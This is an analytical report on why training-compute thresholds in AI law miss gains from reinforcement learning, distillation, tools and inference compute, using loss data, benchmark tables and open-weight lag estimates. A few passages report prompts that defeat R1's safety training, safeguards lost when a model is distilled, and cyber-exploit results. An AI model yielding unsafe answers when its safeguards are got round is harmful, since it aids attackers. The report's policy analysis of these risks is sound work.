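The method works only if the base model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem once in ten tries, a group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of containing at least one success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, only about one group in 600 will contain a success. In the other groups, every attempt earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

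In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the many techniques of modern AI as "mostly harnessing the intelligence" that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. If that is right, the base model limits what post-training can achieve. This doesn't help a regulator much, because nobody knows where the limit lies until someone has done the post-training. A base model that looked harmless in its first version may become much more capable with further post-training.

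Much useful work has no answer key, so developers train separate models, called reward models, to grade attempts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers also build practice environments with tools, tasks and scoring rules. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026).

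### Why a little extra training can go a long way

A little more pretraining barely improves a frontier model. The fit that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 predicts that 10% more compute lowers the loss by about half a percent. OpenAI got much larger gains by spending a similar amount of compute on reasoning training. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1 at its highest reasoning setting and found that the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. On the hardest level of a standard mathematics test, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch estimated that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute and that the same amount of further pretraining would have brought a negligible gain.

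The compute figure and the assumption that o1 was built on GPT-4o are Epoch's best guesses, since OpenAI has disclosed neither the compute nor the base model. The highest reasoning setting also makes the model generate more reasoning tokens, so part of the jump comes from inference compute.

Reinforcement learning is productive even though it is a wasteful way to learn. In pretraining, the model gets the correct answer for every token it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get only one signal, right or wrong. Writing each attempt also takes compute before any learning starts.

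The likely explanation is that pretraining leaves easy gains behind. It trains the model to predict all kinds of text, including mistakes, and never directly trains it to get things right. A model that already has the necessary knowledge can then improve a lot with a little training aimed at correctness. This also suggests that returns should fall as developers use up the easy gains, and that the return on o1's training was so large partly because so little training of this kind had been done before.

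### Equal loss, unequal ability

Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much of a model's ability came from pretraining. On 22 November, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, reports that the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and that OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

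The two men were discussing whether developers could base agreed limits on loss, but their figures also help to separate pretraining from post-training. Loss describes the base model and, as Kaplan points out, doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If two models have the same loss and very different abilities, most of the difference probably arose after pretraining.

Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a public index from Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one number on an arbitrary scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic (2026) calls its version an internal "fork". It uses the same method but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician's analysis.

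The losses and Anthropic scores in this table come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column gives the public scores from Epoch AI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
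| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

The three Claude models differ by 10.5 points on Anthropic's index but show no visible difference in loss. OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss fell by only 0.002.

GPT-4.5 is the most telling case, because OpenAI gained more from reasoning training on a weaker base model. GPT-4.5's base model was clearly better than o3's, with a perplexity of about 2.40 against 2.46. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. Yet GPT-4.5 scored 12 points below o3. Better pretraining did seem to help, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o, though some of that gain may also come from better post-training.

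*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, draws a much broader conclusion from the same data. It finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), and infers that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are 27 points apart on Epoch's index.

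The evidence for this longer comparison is weaker. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the new tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, so a better base model can have the same loss as its predecessor. The blog mentions this problem and the small sample of code. The comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 is safer because all three came after the tokenizer change.

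Anthropic's newer models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248, but the score on Anthropic's index rose from 169.9 to 174.6, according to 机器之心. An unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 has a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scores 1.6 points lower. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, Anthropic's loss and scores have both improved a great deal, so the 2026 figures aren't enough to separate the effect of post-training cleanly from that of better base models.

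### The gaps in months of progress

Comparing a gap of 10 or 20 points with the usual pace of progress shows whether it is large. Epoch AI finds the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. For models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the rate was 6 points a year. The next table applies both rates to the gaps on Epoch's public index.

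| Models | Gap in points | Time between releases | Time needed at 14 points a year | Time needed at 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 11.8 | 8 months | 10 months | 24 months |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 13.9 | 7 months | 12 months | 28 months |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 18.3 | 11 months | 16 months | 37 months |

At the current pace, post-training alone seems to have added ten to sixteen months of progress to base models of nearly constant quality. That comparison is somewhat circular, since o1 and o3 are among the models that set the current pace. At the older rate, the gaps amount to two or three years. That rate is a better guide to what developers could have expected without reasoning training, though it also includes some gains from ordinary post-training.

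The choice of index matters little for these seven models, because each model's scores on the two versions differ by less than two points. Anthropic's trend line for its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 also rises at nearly the same rate, about 13.6 points a year. The indexes differ more for later models, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 169.9 points on Anthropic's version and 162.5 on Epoch's. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic also tests Claude in its best internal setup but OpenAI's models only in their public one, so Anthropic's index is more reliable for comparing models from one company than for comparing the two companies.

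Reasoning training may not explain all of the faster pace. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about five months before the first reasoning models were released. Epoch says only that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and of reinforcement learning at the leading labs.

### Loss is not compute

The loss figures are good evidence that the stages after pretraining matter a great deal, but they don't show how many operations training took, which is what a legal threshold counts. A developer can lower the loss with better data or a better design as well as with more compute, so two base models with equal loss may have needed quite different amounts of compute. Equal loss also doesn't prove that models share a base, though the three Sonnets' identical losses make a shared base plausible.

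The losses also can't be compared across companies. OpenAI's are about three times as high as Anthropic's, but this does not mean that its models predict text three times as badly. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word. If a model's total loss on a word is 1.2, its loss per token is 1.2 when the tokenizer treats the word as one token and 0.4 when it splits the word into three, although the model predicts the word equally well in both cases.

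OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed little about how much compute they used for reinforcement learning, so readers can't work out from the table how many points each extra operation added. OpenAI may have used only slightly more compute to train o3 this way than o1, or many times as much.

The relation between loss and ability has also shifted in the other direction. Cotra and colleagues fitted a line to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. METR saw no comparable acceleration in the capabilities index, according to 机器之心. A regulator relying on loss would have underestimated progress in 2024 and might have overestimated it in 2026.

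GPT-5 provides better evidence about compute itself. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 came out later and scores 12 points higher. In Epoch's account, OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because doing the same with GPT-4.5 would have required many more experiments and a lot of high-quality training data, and competition left little time for either. This is an outside estimate, not a disclosure by OpenAI, but if it is correct, ranking the company's two flagship models by total training compute would put the lower-scoring one first.

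### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare improvements of different kinds by converting them into compute. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same benefit without it. Let f(C) be the score that developers reach with training compute C and the older method. If an improvement lifts a model with compute C to a score s, then

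compute-equivalent gain = C\* / C, where f(C\*) = s

A gain of 5 means that the improved model performs like an unimproved one with five times its training compute.

Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They surveyed published results and ran no experiments of their own. The survey covered tool use, prompting, programs that call a model repeatedly, methods for choosing the best of several answers, and better fine-tuning data. Most of these enhancements improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

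That survey matches the range of 5 to 20 that Heim and Koessler used in 2024, when they predicted that further gains would be incremental. The survey predates reasoning models, and many of the techniques it covers improve how a finished model is used rather than how it is trained.

DeepSeek is a newer case with enough public information for a rough calculation. The company released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, less than four weeks later. It trained the base, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. This took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula. If the reinforcement learning for R1 took a further fifth of that, as Epoch estimates for R1-Zero, the total was 3.9 × 10^24, or 39% of the European threshold.

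On Epoch's index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, a difference of 6.6 points. Meta's Llama 3.1 models give an idea of how much extra pretraining would have produced the same gain. Meta trained all three sizes on about the same amount of text, so compute grew in line with parameter count. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters took almost nine times the compute and raised the score by 10.1 points, while going from 70 billion to 405 billion took nearly six times the compute and raised it by only 3.5.

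At the rate of improvement between the two smaller models, a gain of 6.6 points takes about four times as much compute. At the rate between the two larger ones, it takes about 28 times as much. R1 would then match a V3-style model trained with between 1.3 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 operations. This means that R1, which is well under the European threshold, performed like a model above it trained by the older method.

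This result depends heavily on how many index points a tenfold increase in compute is assumed to add. Meta's earlier Llama 2 models gained about 15 points from a tenfold increase. At that rate, R1's gain would match only a 2.7-fold increase, and the equivalent compute would be 8.9 × 10^24, just below the 10^25 threshold. The index scores are also uncertain by several points. Epoch's 90% range for V3 is 128.6 to 135.6. The calculation is therefore only accurate to an order of magnitude.

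R1 is also some evidence that post-training can make up for far more pretraining, which Heim and Koessler doubted. It scored about the same as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when releasing it a month later. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the compute for GPT-4.5, but it was probably at least ten times R1's. R1's score is partly due to DeepSeek's efficient base model, which came within five points of GPT-4.5 before any reasoning training. Still, the forecast of merely incremental gains looks too cautious, at least for the abilities this index measures.

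A compute-equivalent gain is specific to a task, so a single multiplier for post-training would hide differences between abilities. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers helps most with mathematics, programming and similar work, and much less with remembering obscure facts. It would therefore probably improve a model's skill at cyberattacks, where a program can check whether an attack worked, more than its knowledge of rare pathogens.

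### The laws count this compute too

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that new AI laws largely rest on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs are how AI becomes more capable, just as that approach might be "hitting a wall". The loss data support a shift to other methods in 2024 and 2025, but not the idea that pretraining has hit a wall, since it has improved quickly again in 2026.

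The laws also count compute used after pretraining. Executive Order 14110 added pretraining and post-training compute together, and the European rules also include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, as Epoch AI explains. California's law expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Moving compute from pretraining to post-training therefore does not lower a developer's total.

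This matters more as developers spend more on post-training. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. At the middle of those ranges, a stage that starts at 10% of pretraining compute would catch up in about five months. That growth rate, about a thousandfold a year, cannot last because it would soon require more chips than anyone has. But post-training can now add significantly to a model's total compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining ended 3% below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. If the model received proportionally as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero did, its total would be about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold.

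Adding the stages together still counts every operation equally. Two models can each have a total of 9 × 10^24 operations, one almost all from pretraining and the other with a third from reinforcement learning, and the second may be far more capable. This distortion should shrink over time, because a developer with a fixed amount of compute will keep moving it to the stage that brings more improvement until extra compute helps about equally in either. Even then, the same total will produce a more capable model than it did when legislators chose the threshold, because developers now have a better way to use the compute. Counting post-training keeps developers from hiding compute in a later stage, but a given total still won't indicate the same level of danger as it did before.

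The usual count of training compute also leaves out some relevant compute, such as that used for reward models. Epoch AI notes that training and running these models can take substantial compute and directly affects what the main model learns.

Post-training also makes it harder to know a model's total compute in advance, and being able to know it was one of the practical advantages of a threshold. Developers run reinforcement learning in rounds and decide whether to run more after seeing what the last one achieved. Over eight months, Anthropic released three versions of Sonnet with the same pretraining loss. A model that starts below a threshold could likewise cross it long after release, when many people are already using it.

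## Small models trained on the output of larger ones

Developers can also give a model reasoning ability by training it on text written by a more capable model. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 worked answers, most of them from its R1 model, and it scored about as well as OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and science. This method, called distillation, probably lets a developer reach a given level of broad ability with several times less training compute, and a single narrow skill with far less still. It works less well for factual knowledge, long tasks and unfamiliar problems.

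### What "small" and "match" can mean

When people say that small models now match the frontier, "small" can mean few parameters or little training compute. A compute threshold depends only on the compute. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them at a time, while DeepSeek's student model has 32 billion in total. But the student began as Qwen2.5, a base model that Alibaba had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, against roughly 3.9 × 10^24 for R1 including its reinforcement learning. Measured by training compute, the student and the teacher are therefore nearly the same size.

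"Match" is just as vague. A model can equal today's best systems or those of a year ago, on one test or across a broad range of work. A high score in a mathematics competition is weak evidence that a model could help someone attack a power grid.

### How distillation works

In the original method, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Take the words "The capital of Australia is". In ordinary pretraining, the student would see only the word that came next in the document. A teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 0.90 for "Canberra", 0.07 for "Sydney" and very little for anything else. The training program then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

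loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The student gets more information from each token this way, including which wrong answers are plausible, so it needs less text. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the compute used for the teacher.

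Companies that sell access to a model rarely reveal all these probabilities, so developers now often use only the teacher's text. They collect questions, have the teacher write out its reasoning and an answer to each, and throw away the poor responses. Then they fine-tune the student on the rest. The student can be any company's base model.

Training a small model on a larger model's output is much more efficient than reinforcement learning, because the small model can learn from a solution that it would almost never find itself, and it learns from every token.

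### DeepSeek's students and s1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports on six student models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on the 800,000 samples without reinforcement learning. In the same month, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested how little data was needed by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 examples from a Google model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and the o1-mini scores are as listed in *s1*.

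| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1 student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| s1, 32 billion | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| o1-mini | 70.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

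The 32-billion-parameter student narrowly beat o1-mini on all three tests. AIME has 30 problems, so a lead of 2.6 points is less than one problem. The 7-billion-parameter student beat o1-mini only on MATH-500 and was well behind on the other two.

The comparison between the 7-billion-parameter student and GPT-4o matters more for a compute threshold. The student's training took about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold. Epoch AI's rough guess for GPT-4o is 4 × 10^25, about fifty times as much. Yet the student solved six times as many AIME problems and did about equally well on the science questions. GPT-4o had no reasoning training and was eight months older, so distillation doesn't account for the whole difference. But a regulator who used compute to decide which of the two to test for mathematical ability would have chosen GPT-4o, the weaker one.

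DeepSeek also tested whether the small model could have learned to reason without a larger model's output. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored far below the distilled one on AIME and lower on every other test, including a programming benchmark (40.2 against 57.2). DeepSeek concluded that small models trained this way may need enormous compute and might still not match distilled ones.

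Developers can combine the two methods. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists a Skywork model made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. It solved 79.7% of the AIME problems, practically the same as R1, which shows that a student can catch up with its teacher on a test with checkable answers. A 7-billion-parameter model with similar training reached 69.8%, level with o1-mini.

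### A thousand examples

Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a solution to each. They removed questions that either of two ordinary Qwen models could answer, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $20 at a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour per chip. In that time the chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations, less than a thousandth of 1% of the number Alibaba used to train the base model.

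The score on AIME rose from 26.7% to 50%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers made the model continue whenever it would have stopped, which uses more inference compute. On the science questions, the model gained about ten points but stayed well below o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which scored 73.3%.

The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Training on a thousand random examples gave 36.7% on AIME, compared with 50% for the selected ones. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% but took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 50% and 53.3% is a single problem, and the extra data may not have helped at all.

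Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct, so the student can't have gained much from the answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already given it the ability to reason and that fine-tuning merely activated it. If so, the $20 understates the cost of a reasoning model, because the method needs a base model that cost millions. But that base model was free to download, so anyone could make it much better at mathematics with too little compute for any threshold to reasonably count.

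### Small models in 2026

Both experiments are early demonstrations, and this kind of training can easily improve results in mathematics competitions. Newer small models do well on practical work too. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, uses only 10 billion of its 230 billion parameters at a time. According to the website Brain Drip, in February 2026 it solved 80.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's flagship from the previous November, solved 80.9%.

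MiniMax's model is small in training compute, which is what the thresholds measure. If MiniMax used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, pretraining took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the European threshold. However, the near-tie is on only one benchmark, and developers have a strong incentive to train for it because it is popular.

All 230 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, which is far too many for a gaming computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single top gaming chip, priced under $2,500, could run smaller models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that the true lag may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks. Even a one-year lag would be short compared with the several years a law can take to pass.

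### The lag behind closed models

The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and R1 was 130 days behind, so the lag has been short for some time and shows no clear trend.

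Other general measures agree fairly well. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its capabilities index from January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. It found that open models reached tasks of 8 to 12 hours about 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla promotes open software, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

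The lag is longer in cybersecurity, one of the dangers lawmakers had in mind. Barry compared models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). He found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had judged its predecessor, GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

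According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei's estimate, since a developer can catch up on general benchmarks before it catches up in hacking.

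### The compute behind open-weight models

Several of the leading open-weight models are large, so these lags don't show that little compute is enough. Few developers disclose how much text they trained on, so the next table assumes 33 trillion tokens, DeepSeek's figure, for every model. It also counts only pretraining. The figures for all but DeepSeek's model could easily be off by a factor of two.

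| Model | Active parameters | Estimated pretraining compute | Share of European threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 | 206% |
| Amazon Ergo | 55 billion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 109% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 7.9 × 10^24 | 79% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10 billion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 20% |

On these estimates, the training compute of the leading open-weight models is clustered around the European threshold, and even the largest model used about a fifth of the 10^26 operations that the American laws set as their threshold. A developer can apparently come within a few months of the frontier without approaching the American threshold.

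Distillation is only part of the reason. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute and concludes that distillation probably narrows the gap several-fold but doesn't close it. The evidence is thin. For models distilled from R1, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on the science questions and several orders of magnitude on mathematics. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size across several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but other improvements also contributed.

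If distillation reduces the compute needed for broad ability fivefold, a distilled model needs 2 × 10^24 operations to equal an ordinary one at the European threshold, and 2 × 10^25 to equal one at the American threshold. Lawmakers could correct for that by lowering the threshold. A saving of several orders of magnitude on one narrow skill is much harder to correct for, because any threshold low enough to catch such a model would also catch a huge number of harmless ones. Whether compute thresholds can still work therefore depends on whether dangerous abilities are more like broad knowledge or more like a narrow skill such as mathematics.

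### What transfers badly

A model stores facts in its parameters, so a small model has room for fewer of them. The 1.5-billion-parameter student in DeepSeek's experiment solved 84% of the problems in MATH-500 but answered only 34% of the graduate-level science questions correctly, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models also tend to do worse when a task requires a lot of recall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), which covers 14 reasoning models, including some of R1's students, reports that thinking for longer is not yet an effective way to improve performance on such tasks.

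As with reasoning training, this is more reassuring about biological weapons than about cyberattacks. But a small model that can search the internet may not need to remember the facts.

The ability to do long tasks is harder to transfer because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds only 13% of the time, though the two would look almost the same on a short test. A student trained on a teacher's successful work has also seen few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, argues that reasoning across many environments typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning in addition to training on a teacher's output.

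The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured such a difference in cybersecurity. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like a closed model from four months earlier. On longer exercises, which require a model to work its way through a simulated network, it performed like one from seven months earlier. Open-weight models that AISI tested earlier lagged by six to ten months, so the gap is shrinking.

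There is a similar gap on unfamiliar problems. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may have trained on the public questions or on very similar ones. If so, a regulator who relied on public benchmarks would overrate these models and might worry about some of them too early.

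### Is it enough to regulate the teacher?

A defender of thresholds can accept all of this and reply that a capable student needs a capable teacher. If training the teacher took an enormous run, the law already covers the source of the danger. The evidence partly supports this reply. Open models have followed closed ones without overtaking them, and DeepSeek wrote that further progress may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

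The reply fails if the teacher is below the threshold too, as R1 was. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Generating them would take R1 about 3 × 10^20 operations, and training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once would take about 8 × 10^20. Both are negligible beside the 3.5 × 10^24 used to train the student's base model. Even if a regulator added all 3.9 × 10^24 operations used to train R1 to the student's total, it would come to 7.4 × 10^24, still under the European threshold.

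When the teacher is above the threshold, the problem is that many of its safeguards don't carry over to the student. In DeepSeek's tests with prompts designed to defeat safety training, R1 gave unsafe answers 86% of the time when it ran alone and 4% of the time behind the company's external filter. Someone who downloads R1, or a student trained on its answers, doesn't get that filter. A law can require the teacher's developer to test for dangerous abilities and guard its own service, but the student's developer may be a different company in another country.

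If a large model's weights are open, any control on training smaller models on its output has to come before release. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and people can generate as many training examples as they like on their own machines without anyone noticing. Yet the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models and reportedly no open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

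A developer that offers the teacher model only through a paid interface can watch for suspicious traffic, close accounts and hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI has done since o1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. At $25 per million tokens, they would cost $2.5 million, and the 4 billion needed to distil R1 would cost $100,000. A developer can probably spot the larger purchase, but it has little chance of noticing 1,000 answers like those used for s1.

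In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, investors at Sequoia Capital expect enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive for Chinese companies but not to stop state-backed efforts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to verify that developers haven't used distillation to get around a threshold.

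A developer could keep its best model private or offer it only to selected customers. This would keep the model's answers from competitors, but also from the public, and the developer would give up most of the revenue.

Regulating the teacher model is still useful as an early warning. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Open-weight models lag by four to seven months, so governments could expect them to reach similar ability between August and November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from 29 October in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working one-click attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Software makers had about six months after the April warning to shorten the delay between publishing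 a fix and delivering it.

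## Getting more from a finished model with tools and inference compute

People can also get more out of a model without any more training. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that when each attempt could use 2.5 million tokens, the leading models had an 80% chance of solving hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the same models had an 80% chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Training-compute thresholds don't capture this gain because the models' training compute didn't change. Safety tests can also miss it if the testers set a low token limit.

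### More ability from the same parameters

Elicitation means getting a finished model to show its full ability. The simplest method is a better prompt. Asking a model to "think step by step" makes it write out intermediate steps before it answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites experiments in which this improved results on tasks where using larger models had stopped helping. A prompt adds some inference compute but no training compute, so the developer's count toward a threshold doesn't change.

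Tools extend what a model can look up or do. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, testers gave models web search and bioinformatics software and asked for the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering. Recent models found the sequences even when the instructions did not name them, but still struggled to design a whole plasmid. Developers often train their models to use tools, and the laws count that training, but anyone can connect a new tool later without more training.

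An agent program, or scaffold, runs the model in a loop. It gives the model the task, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result and prompts the model for the next action. More elaborate programs have several copies of the model propose actions and other copies rate them. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on the software benchmark SWE-bench by almost 40% over the best model in a simple loop. Writing such a program is ordinary software work, so it doesn't affect the compute count either.

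Repeated sampling means having the model try many times and then selecting an answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries and a 99% chance in 5,000. In a review of capability measures, METR (2026) cites results showing that AlphaCode, an early system for programming competitions, solved close to 0% of problems with one try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

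The user still has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones. That is easy if a program can test each answer. Without such a program, the user can pick the most common answer or have another model grade them all. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, the results from these methods stopped improving after several hundred samples.

Finally, a user or developer can let the model reason for longer. Models learn to use long reasoning well mostly through reinforcement learning, and the laws count that compute once. Afterwards, the model can write a thousand tokens or a million before it answers without adding to its training total.

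*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches duties to inference compute. Europe's code of practice for the most advanced models does require developers to consider inference compute when they assess risk. This requirement helps with models the law already covers, but it doesn't extend the law to smaller models.

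### The exchange rate between training and inference

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third as many as training on a token. DeepSeek's R1, with 37 billion active parameters, therefore uses about 7.4 × 10^14 operations to write a 10,000-token answer. A million such answers take 7.4 × 10^20, or about one five-thousandth of R1's training compute. Someone with a single hard problem can use vastly more inference than normal and still use far less compute than a larger training run would.

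Extra inference compute can replace some training, and several researchers have estimated how much. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Ord (2025) estimates that ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats a 2023 rule of thumb that each technique saves about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of training compute. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that the trade usually works only across a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond that.

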